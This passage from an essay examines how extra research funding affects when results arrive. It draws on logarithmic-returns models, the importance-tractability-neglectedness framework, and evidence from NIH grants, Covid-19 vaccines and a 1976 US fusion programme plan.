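In the example, the annual budget is €100 million and has always grown at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, which is consistent with the past total of €1 billion. Total spending then also grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches €100 billion in 46 years. Its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so the chance of success is the same every year, at about 2.2 per cent. The gift saves 36.5 days if the solution is about to arrive, but less than half a day if it arrives in year 46, when the annual budget is a hundred times as large. The average saving is about eight days.

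Cotton-Barratt's simplified formula for the expected benefit of one extra unit of resources is

p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z)).

Here B is the yearly benefit of having a solution, R(0) is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. The growth rate cancels out because faster growth brings the solution sooner but also shortens the time a later budget takes to fund the last stretch of work.

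In the example, p is 1 and the logarithm is 4.6, so the gift saves 36.5/4.6 days, or about 8. This is less than the proportional rule's answer because the budget grows, not because the cost is uncertain. When the budget was level, the gift saved the full 36.5 days. The reduction also disappears if the budget grows only because the research makes progress, since the gift then brings the field's later funding forward too.

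*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, a post in which Cotton-Barratt invited readers to try the formula, uses fusion as its example. He put current spending at $5 billion a year, after finding a figure of $1.5 billion and raising it to include contributions other than money. He guessed that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1 per cent of the world economy, and gave it a 50 per cent chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. The result is

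(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) = $22 of benefit per dollar.

A wrong guess about difficulty has only a modest effect. If the 50 per cent chance of success required 1,000 times past spending, the answer would be $14, and if it required only ten times, $43. Errors in the other inputs change the answer proportionally. Cotton-Barratt put spending on anti-ageing research at $1 billion a year and said this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. He estimated that a breakthrough would add 250 million years of healthy life every year, with a 20 per cent chance of success by 300 times past spending. Those figures imply a cost of about $114 per year of healthy life. His estimate for an earlier talk was about a hundred times more favourable.

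The gift also frees money that other funders would have spent on the work it replaced. Cotton-Barratt suggested valuing that money at perhaps 80 per cent of its face value if its owners would spend it on projects nearly as good. In the fusion example, if funding grows at the rate of interest, this adds about nine cents per dollar, which is trivial next to $22. He expected the freed money to matter more for problems close to a solution, though rarely by more than a factor of two.

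A funder who pays for all the work instead chooses between spending a dollar now, for some chance of having the solution a year sooner, and keeping it for a year to earn interest. Let z be total spending, B the yearly benefit of a solution and i the interest rate. If each extra dollar has a k/z chance of bringing the solution, the funder should keep spending until kB/z falls to i, which happens when z = kB/i. With interest at 3 per cent and k at 1/15, which roughly means an even chance of success within 1,000 times the research done so far, total spending should be about twice the yearly benefit.

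### From one problem to a whole field

So far, the logarithm has described the chance of solving a single problem. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that results across a whole field would follow the same curve if the field contained many different problems. He meant "law" as a good first approximation, as in Moore's law.

Suppose a field has ten problems that cost €1 million each to solve, ten that cost €10 million each and ten that cost €100 million each. All 30 are equally useful, and researchers solve the cheapest first. The first €10 million solves ten problems, the next €100 million solves ten more, and the next €1 billion solves the last ten. Each batch of results costs ten times as much as the one before.

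Cotton-Barratt's general argument depends on the costs of solving problems being spread fairly smoothly over several powers of ten, and on benefits being unrelated to cost. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, since progress then comes in a single jump. Researchers don't have to know which problems are cheapest. If they know every problem's cost and benefit and start with the best value, returns are still roughly logarithmic over a central range. If they know nothing and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems, they still solve the cheap ones first.

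Cotton-Barratt tested that last case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally useful problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of an extra unit, but in the spreadsheet that value fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The value fell more slowly than logarithmic returns predict because researchers had fewer unsolved problems left to divide their effort among. He doubted that this happens often in real fields, where work usually raises new questions.

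If the law holds and a field's resources grow exponentially, its results should rise in a straight line over time, which researchers can check. For example, Cotton-Barratt supposed that medical research had grown by 3 per cent a year while adding about six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. On those assumptions, each 3 per cent rise in total research adds 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14.

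A one-off gift equal to one year's medical research would at first put the field a year ahead. About 23 years later, when the total has doubled, the same gift would put it only half a year ahead, adding 0.3 months of healthy life. Under this law, the time saved therefore shrinks as other people's budgets grow, as it does under x/F(T).

### How good is the evidence?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed logarithmic returns for science in 1978. He observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rose steadily while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt, who made the same prediction from theory before coming across Rescher's work, added that approvals of new drugs in the United States had followed a roughly straight line while spending grew exponentially.

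Patterns like these fit the law of logarithmic returns, but they would also appear if extra money had no effect and discoveries arrived at a steady rate for some other reason. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing cases with different funding over the same length of time. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledged that drug approvals might have slowed relative to spending for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

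Whether another of his examples shows logarithmic returns depends on how one measures progress. When an industry doubles the number of units it has made, the cost of each unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage. Returns are logarithmic if progress means the number of times costs have halved, but they follow a power law if it means the number of units a euro buys. A donor waiting for a product to reach a particular price can use either description, but someone who wants to value progress in general has to choose a scale first.

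*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest data set, covering 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. The number of publications grew exponentially, but an index of knowledge based on how the publications cite each other grew almost linearly, as did the same index for patents. The index also grew linearly within individual disciplines, with changes of slope that tended to coincide with breakthroughs.

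Some of this pattern may come from how the index is calculated. Kang and colleagues defined it as the difference between two entropies, which measure how much information a network holds. The entropy of a network of papers cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of papers. So if the number of papers grows exponentially, the index's maximum rises linearly, whatever the papers contain. Kang and colleagues note that the index is new and not yet widely accepted. They also measured effort in papers, not money.

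Progress is easier to measure in mathematics, because a conjecture is either settled or not. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an online essay on choosing between causes, argues that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year. Since the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially, the essay concludes that returns to their effort are roughly logarithmic. Its data come from *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), which examined 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 of them settled. A 1 per cent chance of settlement each year fitted the data about as well as anything else Hisano and Sornette tried.

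However, Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were too sparse, and conditions too changeable, for a meaningful conclusion. Their other figures also suggest that returns were not logarithmic. The number of conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If the number of mathematicians per conjecture stayed about the same, the chance of proof would be constant even without diminishing returns. The number of settled conjectures grew by 3.5 per cent a year, so total output rose exponentially rather than linearly. The number of mathematicians probably grew faster than world population, so there may have been some diminishing returns, but the data don't show how large they were.

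The sociologist Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. According to Cotton-Barratt, he found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. If the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress, a young field that grows a hundredfold gets ten times the results, far more than it would under a logarithmic relationship. Cotton-Barratt's theory also allows for higher returns early in a field and lower returns near its end.

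### Where the logarithm fails

A commenter on the tractability essay described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", to be assumed until one knows more about a problem. Even before anyone had spent money on a Covid-19 vaccine, it was clear that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million offered no real chance of success, because distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have offered a good chance.

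Cotton-Barratt had already pointed out that a problem with a large, predictable part does not follow the logarithmic pattern. Suppose a product needs €1 billion of factories plus a discovery that might cost anything from €10 million to €10 billion. Spending less than €1.01 billion in total has no chance of success. At €2 billion the chance is 67 per cent, because that covers the factories and any discovery costing up to €1 billion. Nearly all of the early money looks useless in such a calculation, although the factories are as necessary as the discovery.

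A known but slow method has the opposite effect. If researchers could always finish by brute force for €10 billion, the chance of success might rise logarithmically with spending as they looked for a cheaper way, then jump to 100 per cent at €10 billion. Neither complication changes the time saved if the field has a constant budget and continues until it succeeds, because the gift still replaces the last €10 million of spending.

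Other tasks involve no uncertainty worth modelling. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden. Each truckload costs about the same to remove, so progress is proportional to money until the rubbish is gone. A donor should then ask how much of the pile a euro removes, and the amount already spent doesn't matter. One reader replied that only so many trucks fit in a garden, but that limits the speed of the work more than its cost.

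Some problems have no solution, or no known way to begin. The essay mentions teleportation, which the laws of physics may forbid. Cotton-Barratt's formula allows for impossible problems through a low value of p. Cotton-Barratt said that the log-uniform model would be badly wrong for something like interstellar travel, which is possible in principle but clearly not close to being achieved, and that the model needed a further correction for such cases.

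The logarithm also gives absurd results for fields that have received almost no funding. Since the value of an extra euro is proportional to 1/z, it rises without limit as z approaches zero. A commenter on the essay investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and found no organisation to give to. In such a field, the first donation may achieve very little until someone builds an organisation that can spend it.

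The most general objection concerns the range of opportunities open to funders. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another online essay, assumes that opportunities that do a lot of good per euro are rare and mediocre ones are plentiful. Suppose the money that funders could spend on opportunities better than q is proportional to 1/q^α, where q is the benefit per euro. If funders take the best opportunities first, then after they have spent a total of E, the benefit of the next euro is proportional to E^(−1/α). If α is exactly 1, that benefit is proportional to 1/E, and total benefits grow logarithmically. If α is 2, it is proportional to 1/√E, and total benefits grow as the square root of spending.

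Logarithmic returns are therefore one case among many, and returns are better than logarithmic whenever α exceeds 1. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt said he still preferred the log-uniform model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But he thought a power law might suit a funder choosing among research grants, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for, especially once people heard that money was available. He also suggested that if other funders have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones may be about equally good, so returns would fall more slowly at first.

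### Why impact might fall in proportion to money already spent

Many donors use the rule of thumb that a euro does ten times as much good in a field that has received a tenth of the money. The rule comes from the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, whose terms Bruers adapted for cell-based meat. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013, and Cotton-Barratt produced the quantitative version in late 2014. That version multiplies three quantities:

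- importance, the good done by solving one per cent of a problem
- tractability, the percentage of the problem solved by one per cent more resources
- neglectedness, the percentage by which one extra euro raises resources.

An extra euro is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one, so neglectedness is always inversely proportional to the money already spent. The impact of an extra euro falls in the same proportion only if the other two quantities stay constant. Under logarithmic returns they do, because one per cent more money always solves the same share of the problem. Tractability changes with funding under any other curve.

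| Returns to total spending | Value of the next euro after spending has risen tenfold |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 100% of its earlier value |
| Power law with exponent 0.625 | 42% |
| Square root | 32% |
| Logarithmic | 10% |

Open Philanthropy used the second of these curves in 2021 to model donations through GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It has also called logarithmic returns its default for grant-making, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. For a field that has grown tenfold, the choice between the two curves changes the value of the next euro by a factor of four.

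The rule is also ambiguous about which money counts. In Cotton-Barratt's calculation for a sole funder, neglectedness is one divided by total spending to date, but in his formula for a donor among other funders, it is one divided by this year's spending. Total and yearly spending both rise in a steadily growing field, but if funding collapses, yearly spending falls while the total keeps rising. Counting only money raised since the start of 2021, total investment in cultivated meat companies roughly doubled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, which made a dollar about half as valuable by the total-spending measure. Yearly investment fell so steeply that a dollar became nearly 18 times as valuable by the yearly measure. Yearly spending is the right measure if the field will carry on until it succeeds, but total spending matters more if its funders may give up or the result has a deadline.

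*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues from logarithmic returns that tractability rarely differs much between problems. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same chance, which seems extreme for anything solvable. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, which is also rare. The log-uniform model gives similar chances per doubling, at 15 per cent if the remaining uncertainty covers two powers of ten, 10 per cent if it covers three and 5 per cent if it covers six.

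A donor who concludes from this that tractability can be ignored can be fooled by a trick that *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025) calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and the problem looks as neglected as before. If the donor assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the project now seems ten times better, although the money would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

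People make a similar error when they define a problem broadly to estimate its importance but narrowly to estimate its funding. The same essay gives the example of improving how institutions make decisions. This looks both important and neglected because success would bring enormous benefits and few people describe it as their job. But many others already do work that makes institutions more sensible, and counting them would put the field much further along the curve.

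## What has happened when research funding changed

Governments have raised and cut research budgets often enough for economists to check some of the assumptions behind these formulas. Extra money brings a result forward only if it buys more research, that research produces findings, and the lack of those findings was delaying the result. Most of the evidence concerns the first two conditions.

### What extra money buys

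Most research spending pays salaries, so an increase can raise scientists' pay instead of the amount of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee used American survey data on wages and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Dividing the saving in the standard case by 1.3 to 1.5 to correct for this would cut it from 36.5 days to between 24 and 28.

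Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not get the pay rises that other engineers did, which suggests that defence spending caused those rises. She also quotes Goolsbee as saying that computer manufacturers had to pay more for electrical engineers, although they received no federal money. Some government-funded research therefore displaced other research.

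Goolsbee's figure measures how pay across a whole country responds to additional spending. A gift of €10 million won't change what physicists earn nationally, but it could change pay in a speciality with 50 qualified people.

Newer evidence suggests that the number of researchers responds even less to financial incentives than it used to. *Defensive Hiring* compares the number of inventors in each research field with the stock-market value of its patents. It reports that a 1 per cent rise in that value attracted 0.17 per cent more inventors between 1970 and 1995, but only 0.07 per cent more between 1996 and 2019, and 0.14 per cent more over the whole period. If scientists responded to pay in the same way, and a field spent all its money on salaries, 10 per cent more money would buy only 1.2 per cent more scientists, and the rest would go on higher pay. This is an extreme case, because patent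 values are not salaries and a small field can recruit from its neighbours.

A single laboratory can hire much more easily than science as a whole can. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payroll records from 72 American university campuses, which account for 41 per cent of the country's academic research spending. When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, three-quarters of the extra direct spending went to employees, and the laboratory took on more research staff and faculty. But some of those people would otherwise have worked in other laboratories, so adding up the growth of individual laboratories overstates the growth of science.

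Recruiting scientists from other subjects is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied grants for which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen the topic in advance. Each competition offered about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers used data on which scientists applied, and how far the topic was from their earlier work, to infer how much money made a change of direction worthwhile. His summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), estimates that a 30 per cent change took roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

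At that price, a $10 million fund would tempt two or three established scientists to make such a change. They would spend the money on the new subject, so it isn't lost. But a donor who offers ten grants of $1 million will probably hear mostly from people who already do similar work. However, Myers also found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

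He also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and closer to the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. The fading doesn't matter under the proportional rule, because the field keeps the funded work, though it does matter to a donor who expected the newcomers to stay.

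### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the United States raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the increase was 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, but only 66 per cent after adjusting by an index of biomedical research costs, which had risen faster.

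The increase over a level budget paid for nearly two extra years of research at the 1998 rate. If progress were proportional to spending, American medical research should have been almost two years ahead of schedule by the end of 2003. Medical research as a whole has no finishing date against which to check this, so Freeman and Van Reenen looked for extra output instead and found little. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories continued to rise steadily after 1999, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific papers even though they received a larger share of the money.

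The increase may still have produced better papers, or papers that would not otherwise have existed. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it. Most scientists believed the money had sped up discovery, and Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH's director, wrote of whole new fields of research. A later review, *Doubling Down* (2023), calls the effects "mixed, at best".

Universities responded to the growth in funding by constructing research buildings. *NIH in the Post Doubling Era* (Zerhouni, 2006) cites a projection that they would spend $15 billion on new ones in the ten years from 1998, up from $3.2 billion in the eight years before. Buildings take years to finish and scientists take years to train, so many of the new applicants arrived just as the money stopped growing. About 19,000 scientists applied for NIH project grants in 1998, and about 34,000 applied in 2006.

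Freeman and Van Reenen give figures for R01s, the standard grants to individual scientists, and their equivalents. Adding first-time and experienced applicants gives these totals.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Share of applications funded | 31% | 30% | 21% |

Awards rose by 19 per cent during the doubling, far less than the budget. By 2006 the NIH was making fewer of these awards than before the doubling began, although its real budget was still much larger. One reason is that the NIH had already committed most of its money to ongoing projects, which Zerhouni reports took over 80 per cent of the budget. If 80 per cent is committed, a 5 per cent cut in the total budget reduces the money for new grants by a quarter.

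Scientists responded to the shortage by applying more often. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by Freeman and Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that researchers who won grants in 2007 had submitted about two proposals for each award. Because of the cutback, they spent time writing a second proposal, and no budget records that time.

Freeman and Van Reenen blame the speed of the change as well as its reversal. They assume that disruption rises more than proportionately with the number of laboratories a field adds in a year. For example, if disruption is the square of that number, adding ten laboratories in one year causes 100 units of disruption, while adding two a year for five years causes 20. They conclude that a slower increase would probably have produced more research for the same money.

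The doubling was much larger than most changes in funding, so in principle it could show how research progress varies with the amount spent. But it happened once, to one agency, and there is no similar country without the increase to compare against. Real funding then fell sharply, by about 11 per cent as of 2007, which also makes it hard to separate the effects of the growth from those of the cut.

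A second reversal began in 2025, when the NIH terminated or delayed many grants. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) reprints a survey of scientists with NIH funding. More than a quarter had laid off lab members, and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Among those whose grants were cut or delayed, only 35 per cent said the government had fully restored their money by the end of 2025. The survey measured disruption to research but not how many findings were lost as a result, and scientists with losses to report may have been more willing to answer.

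According to the proportional rule, a field that loses €10 million this year and gets it back next year will still reach a distant goal on time. This is doubtful if its laboratories dismiss staff in the meantime, because some of the returning money must then pay to recruit and train new people.

### From grants to findings

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared scientists whose NIH applications scored just above the funding line with those just below it. Scientists so close to the line should be about equally able, so later differences between the groups probably come from the grant. The data covered all applications for standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

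This is the marginal effect of winning a competition, whereas the donor wants to know the effect of adding money to a field. Jacob and Lefgren explain the small difference between winners and losers by noting that many of the losers found money elsewhere. If a loser does the same research with a foundation's money, the comparison shows almost no benefit from the NIH grant, even though the foundation would otherwise have paid for something else. The result therefore gives no reason to think that science would have lost only one paper for every $1.7 million if all its funders had cut their budgets together.

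Sattari and colleagues found a much larger effect by following everyone who worked in a laboratory instead of only its head. They compared each laboratory's output in years when it had more NIH money with its output in years when it had less. An extra $100,000 was associated with about 0.8 more papers, or one for every $125,000. Most of the extra papers did not have the head of the laboratory among their authors, and only about 15% of them acknowledged the grant.

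Even so, the marginal effect was far below the average. The typical laboratory published 27 papers a year and had direct spending of $362,198, which comes to about $13,000 a paper. An extra $100,000 is 28 per cent more money but brought only 3 per cent more papers, so the elasticity is about 0.11. (The elasticity of 0.03 that Sattari and colleagues give seems to be the rise for each extra $100,000.)

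A donor shouldn't use 0.11 as a value for λ. The 27 papers include work that other funders paid for, which makes the average cost of a paper look too low. Sattari and colleagues also warn that the NIH may have given more money to laboratories that were about to become more productive anyway, which would make the effect of funding look too large. A count of papers doesn't show whether any of them removed an obstacle. The average citation score of a laboratory's papers hardly changed with its funding.

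Studies of young scientists have often found no effect on publications. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that British applicants who won awards published no more and were cited no more often than similar applicants who did not win, but later raised considerably more research money. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* likewise reports no gain in papers or citations among Russian winners. In the British case, the award may mainly have changed who received the next grant, which would bring a result forward only if the winner used the later money better than somebody else would have.

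Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, came closer to measuring the effect of money on a field. They divided NIH research into areas, each combining a disease with a type of science, such as cancer and cell signalling. NIH institutes run out of money at different scores, so an area can win extra grants by luck. Suppose ten applications from one area fall within a narrow band around the funding line. About five would win funding by chance alone. If seven do, the area has received two more grants than expected, for reasons that have little to do with its prospects.

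Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effect of NIH money on patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents, or about one for every two to three grants. An early version, summarised in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), put the figure at 3.1. The estimate counts company patents in the area whether or not they cite NIH work, so it accounts for any cuts companies made to their own research in response to the public money.

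When Karnofsky searched the literature in 2014, he found no estimate of the effect of an extra dollar of research funding. This is such an estimate, although it measures patents rather than health. It does not show whether an area that received twice the windfall would have gained twice as many patents or only slightly more.

Half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, which affects the choice of F. Suppose only half of the work the field in the standard case pays for helps its own goal, and research on other subjects contributes an equal amount. The goal is still ten years away, but a gift of €10 million contributes only half as much towards it and saves 18 days instead of 36.5. The other half of the gift helps other fields reach their goals sooner, and a donor who cares about more than one disease should count that too.

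### Larger and smaller grants

Few studies compare the effects of different amounts of money. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) does so for small companies. It uses the US Department of Energy's rankings of research grant applicants to compare companies on either side of the cut-off. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent, and increased its patents and revenue. A second grant of about $1 million, open only to companies that had won the first, had much less effect.

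Howell thought the first grant worked because it paid for a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology was any good. After that, investors learned little from further public money. This fits with returns that diminish quickly as funding grows, but the two grants also came at different stages and went to different sets of companies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of grant size.

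Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, doubts that such programmes add much research, because officials who want to show results have an incentive to pick commercially promising projects, which companies would carry out anyway. Howell's comparison is partial evidence against this, since companies that just missed a first grant did markedly worse than those that just won one. But a programme could still add little research if its best-ranked applicants would have done the work without a grant.

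*Big Science vs. Little Science* plots the impact of Canadian scientists' work against the size of their grants. Scientists with more money had more impact, but grant size explained at most 28 per cent of the differences in their impact. Impact showed no sign of levelling off as grants grew, but all the grants were far below $700,000 a year, the point at which an earlier analysis found that the productivity of NIH-funded scientists levelled off. These comparisons are between different scientists, so if funders give the largest grants to the best ones, the effect of money is weaker than the plotted line suggests.

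Private research may follow a different pattern. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used US census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and estimated that the marginal return to company research had doubled since the 1970s, even though companies were spending far more. If diminishing returns had been the only factor, the marginal return should have fallen as budgets grew.

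Ando and colleagues think companies' discoveries now become obsolete sooner because rivals replace them. A company then needs a higher return each year to justify the expense. A large gain for one company can be partly a loss for another, so the doubling doesn't show that an extra dollar advances technology twice as far as it used to.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Governments had spent heavily in the meantime, including about $18 billion through Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop, make and buy vaccines.

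Much of the time saved had nothing to do with the new money. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began. Its scientists could work so quickly because others had already learned how to make messenger RNA that the body tolerates and, from work on an earlier coronavirus disease, MERS, how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. By contrast, more than 35 years of well-funded research on HIV had not produced a vaccine by 2020.

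Money did let governments back several vaccine candidates at once. Warp Speed supported six, based on three different technologies. As in Scherer's model of parallel attempts, most of the benefit came from not having to pick the right candidate at the start. Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, had to delay their joint candidate in December 2020 because it produced too weak an immune response in older people, so a government that had chosen on experience alone would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

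Companies also made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Suppose a production line costs $500 million and takes nine months to prepare, and the vaccine has an even chance of success. Starting the line before the trial ends wastes $250 million on average, but if the trial succeeds, people get the first doses nine months sooner. The trial result comes no earlier, so the money saves time only if the goal is to vaccinate people rather than to prove that the vaccine works.

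The length of the main trials depended on infections. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people from late July and had 170 cases of Covid-19 by mid-November, of which only eight were among the vaccinated. Roughly,

months to wait = cases needed / (unvaccinated volunteers × monthly infection rate).

If 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.4 per cent of them fall ill each month, a trial that needs 160 cases lasts two months. If the disease were a tenth as common, the same trial would last 20 months or need ten times as many volunteers. Funding can pay for more volunteers, but it can't make the disease more common. The trials went quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease during the pandemic.

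It is not clear how much later the first vaccine would have arrived without public money. Pfizer took no American money for development, although the United States had agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, and BioNTech had a German grant of €375 million. Public funding more clearly affected how soon a second vaccine followed and how many doses were ready, but estimating even these effects requires guessing what the companies would have done on their own. The effort as a whole gives at most a rough average of the time saved per dollar, and does not show what another billion dollars would have achieved.

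### The fusion plan of 1976

Fusion power is a rare case in which officials wrote down in advance how the date would depend on the budget. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), set out five levels of effort, called Logics. Four of them led to a demonstration reactor, a power station meant to show that commercial ones could follow. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the year the reactor starts. The last column gives the average cost per year.

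| Level of effort | Reactor starts | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic II, moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $739 million |
| Logic IV, accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $923 million |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,548 million |

From Logic II to Logic IV, the total cost hardly changes, as the proportional rule assumes. It falls slightly, so the elasticity of speed to yearly spending is about 1.2. Going from Logic IV to Logic V saves three more years but adds $5.4 billion to the total cost, and the elasticity drops to 0.4.

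The plan's detailed budgets explain both results. Logics II, III and IV each spend $2.63 billion on building tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that looked most promising, because the planners assumed the programme would need the same tokamaks at any speed. A faster programme runs for fewer years, so running costs fall from $10.1 billion to $8.3 billion. Under Logic V, the programme builds more machines in parallel instead of waiting to see which designs work, and construction costs nearly double, from $5.7 billion to $10.8 billion.

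The planners started from a nearly fixed list of work and spread it over more or fewer years, so the plan is not independent evidence for the proportional rule. The only exception was Logic I, under which the government would fund research at an arbitrary level. ERDA warned that at that level of funding "a practical fusion power system might never be built". The proportional rule cannot predict that outcome, because dividing a fixed cost by a yearly budget always gives a date, however distant.

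The United States never came close to funding the faster schedules. From the programme's start in the 1950s to 1990, it spent about $11 billion on fusion, in 1990 dollars. Logic II, the slowest schedule with a reactor at the end, would have required about as much in the 13 years from 1978 to 1990 alone ($5.8 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $10 billion to $12 billion in 1990 dollars). No demonstration reactor was running in 1990, 1998 or 2005.

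This comparison can't show whether fusion is late because governments did not pay for it, although people who want more money for fusion often present it as proof. The planners may have been far too optimistic, and $15 billion might have bought no reactor either. Their forecast was never tested because they did not get the budget it assumed.

The government did pay for one early step in the plan, which allows a small test of the schedule. The plan expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor to start in mid-1981, but it first produced plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in December 1982. A delay of a year and a half on one machine is weak evidence about a 20-year programme, though it doesn't suggest that the planners were too cautious.

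ERDA thought that physics could matter as much as money. Under Logic III, a decision in 1979 to wait for more results before choosing the next large machine could have pushed the reactor from 1998 to 2004. This six-year delay, with no fall in the level of effort, would be almost as long as the seven years between Logics II and III. The planners also could not say whether faster schedules were riskier on balance. Faster schedules would leave less time to learn from each machine, but larger budgets would allow more machines in case one performed poorly.

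The programme's goal had also changed by the mid-1980s, which complicates any comparison of budgets. ERAB (1986), a review by the Energy Research Advisory Board for the US government, noted that the official plan no longer explicitly included a prototype power station. Money spent on understanding plasma can't all count towards the $15 billion for building a reactor. The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion research in 1976, so the date depended partly on how much other countries spent.

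### Delays, and the problem with dates

Research funding takes time to produce results, so a study that stops counting too soon will underestimate its effect. In the study by Sattari and colleagues, more than half of the extra papers appeared in the third year after the money arrived. Patents that build on those papers come later, and Azoulay and colleagues did not assume a fixed delay because it varies so much.

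A delay of this kind also changes the formula for growing budgets. If work takes three years to affect the result, money that arrives in the last three years comes too late. A gift therefore replaces the last useful money, which other funders spend in year seven. In the standard case with 20 per cent growth that follows the calendar, the budget at that point is €406 million instead of €739 million, so the gift saves nine days instead of 4.9. With a level budget, an early gift still saves 36.5 days despite the delay.

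Multiplying the estimates in this section together would be a mistake. The figure of 2.7 patents per $10 million already reflects any of a windfall that went on higher salaries in the area that received it. Applying Goolsbee's correction for higher pay, which would reduce the figure to about two, would count those salaries twice. The correction is needed only for a calculation that starts from money and assumes that all of it buys research.

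The grant studies give good reason to doubt that an extra euro produces as many papers as the average euro. But nearly every one measures the effect of only one size of funding change, so they are much weaker evidence for any particular relationship between funding and output. The patent study could be consistent with proportional returns, logarithmic returns or anything in between.

It is hard to measure how funding changes the date of a result because each goal is reached only once. Azoulay and colleagues could compare many research areas whose funding differed by luck, but there was only one first Covid-19 vaccine, and we can't observe when it would have arrived if governments had spent half as much on it. A better test would need many similar goals, such as the first effective drug for each of several hundred rare diseases, with differences in funding that had nothing to do with how close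 each goal was. Windfalls at the NIH's funding lines might provide those differences. Researchers could then measure how many months earlier the diseases with windfalls got their first drugs, and compare the answer with x/F.

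## AI research as a test case

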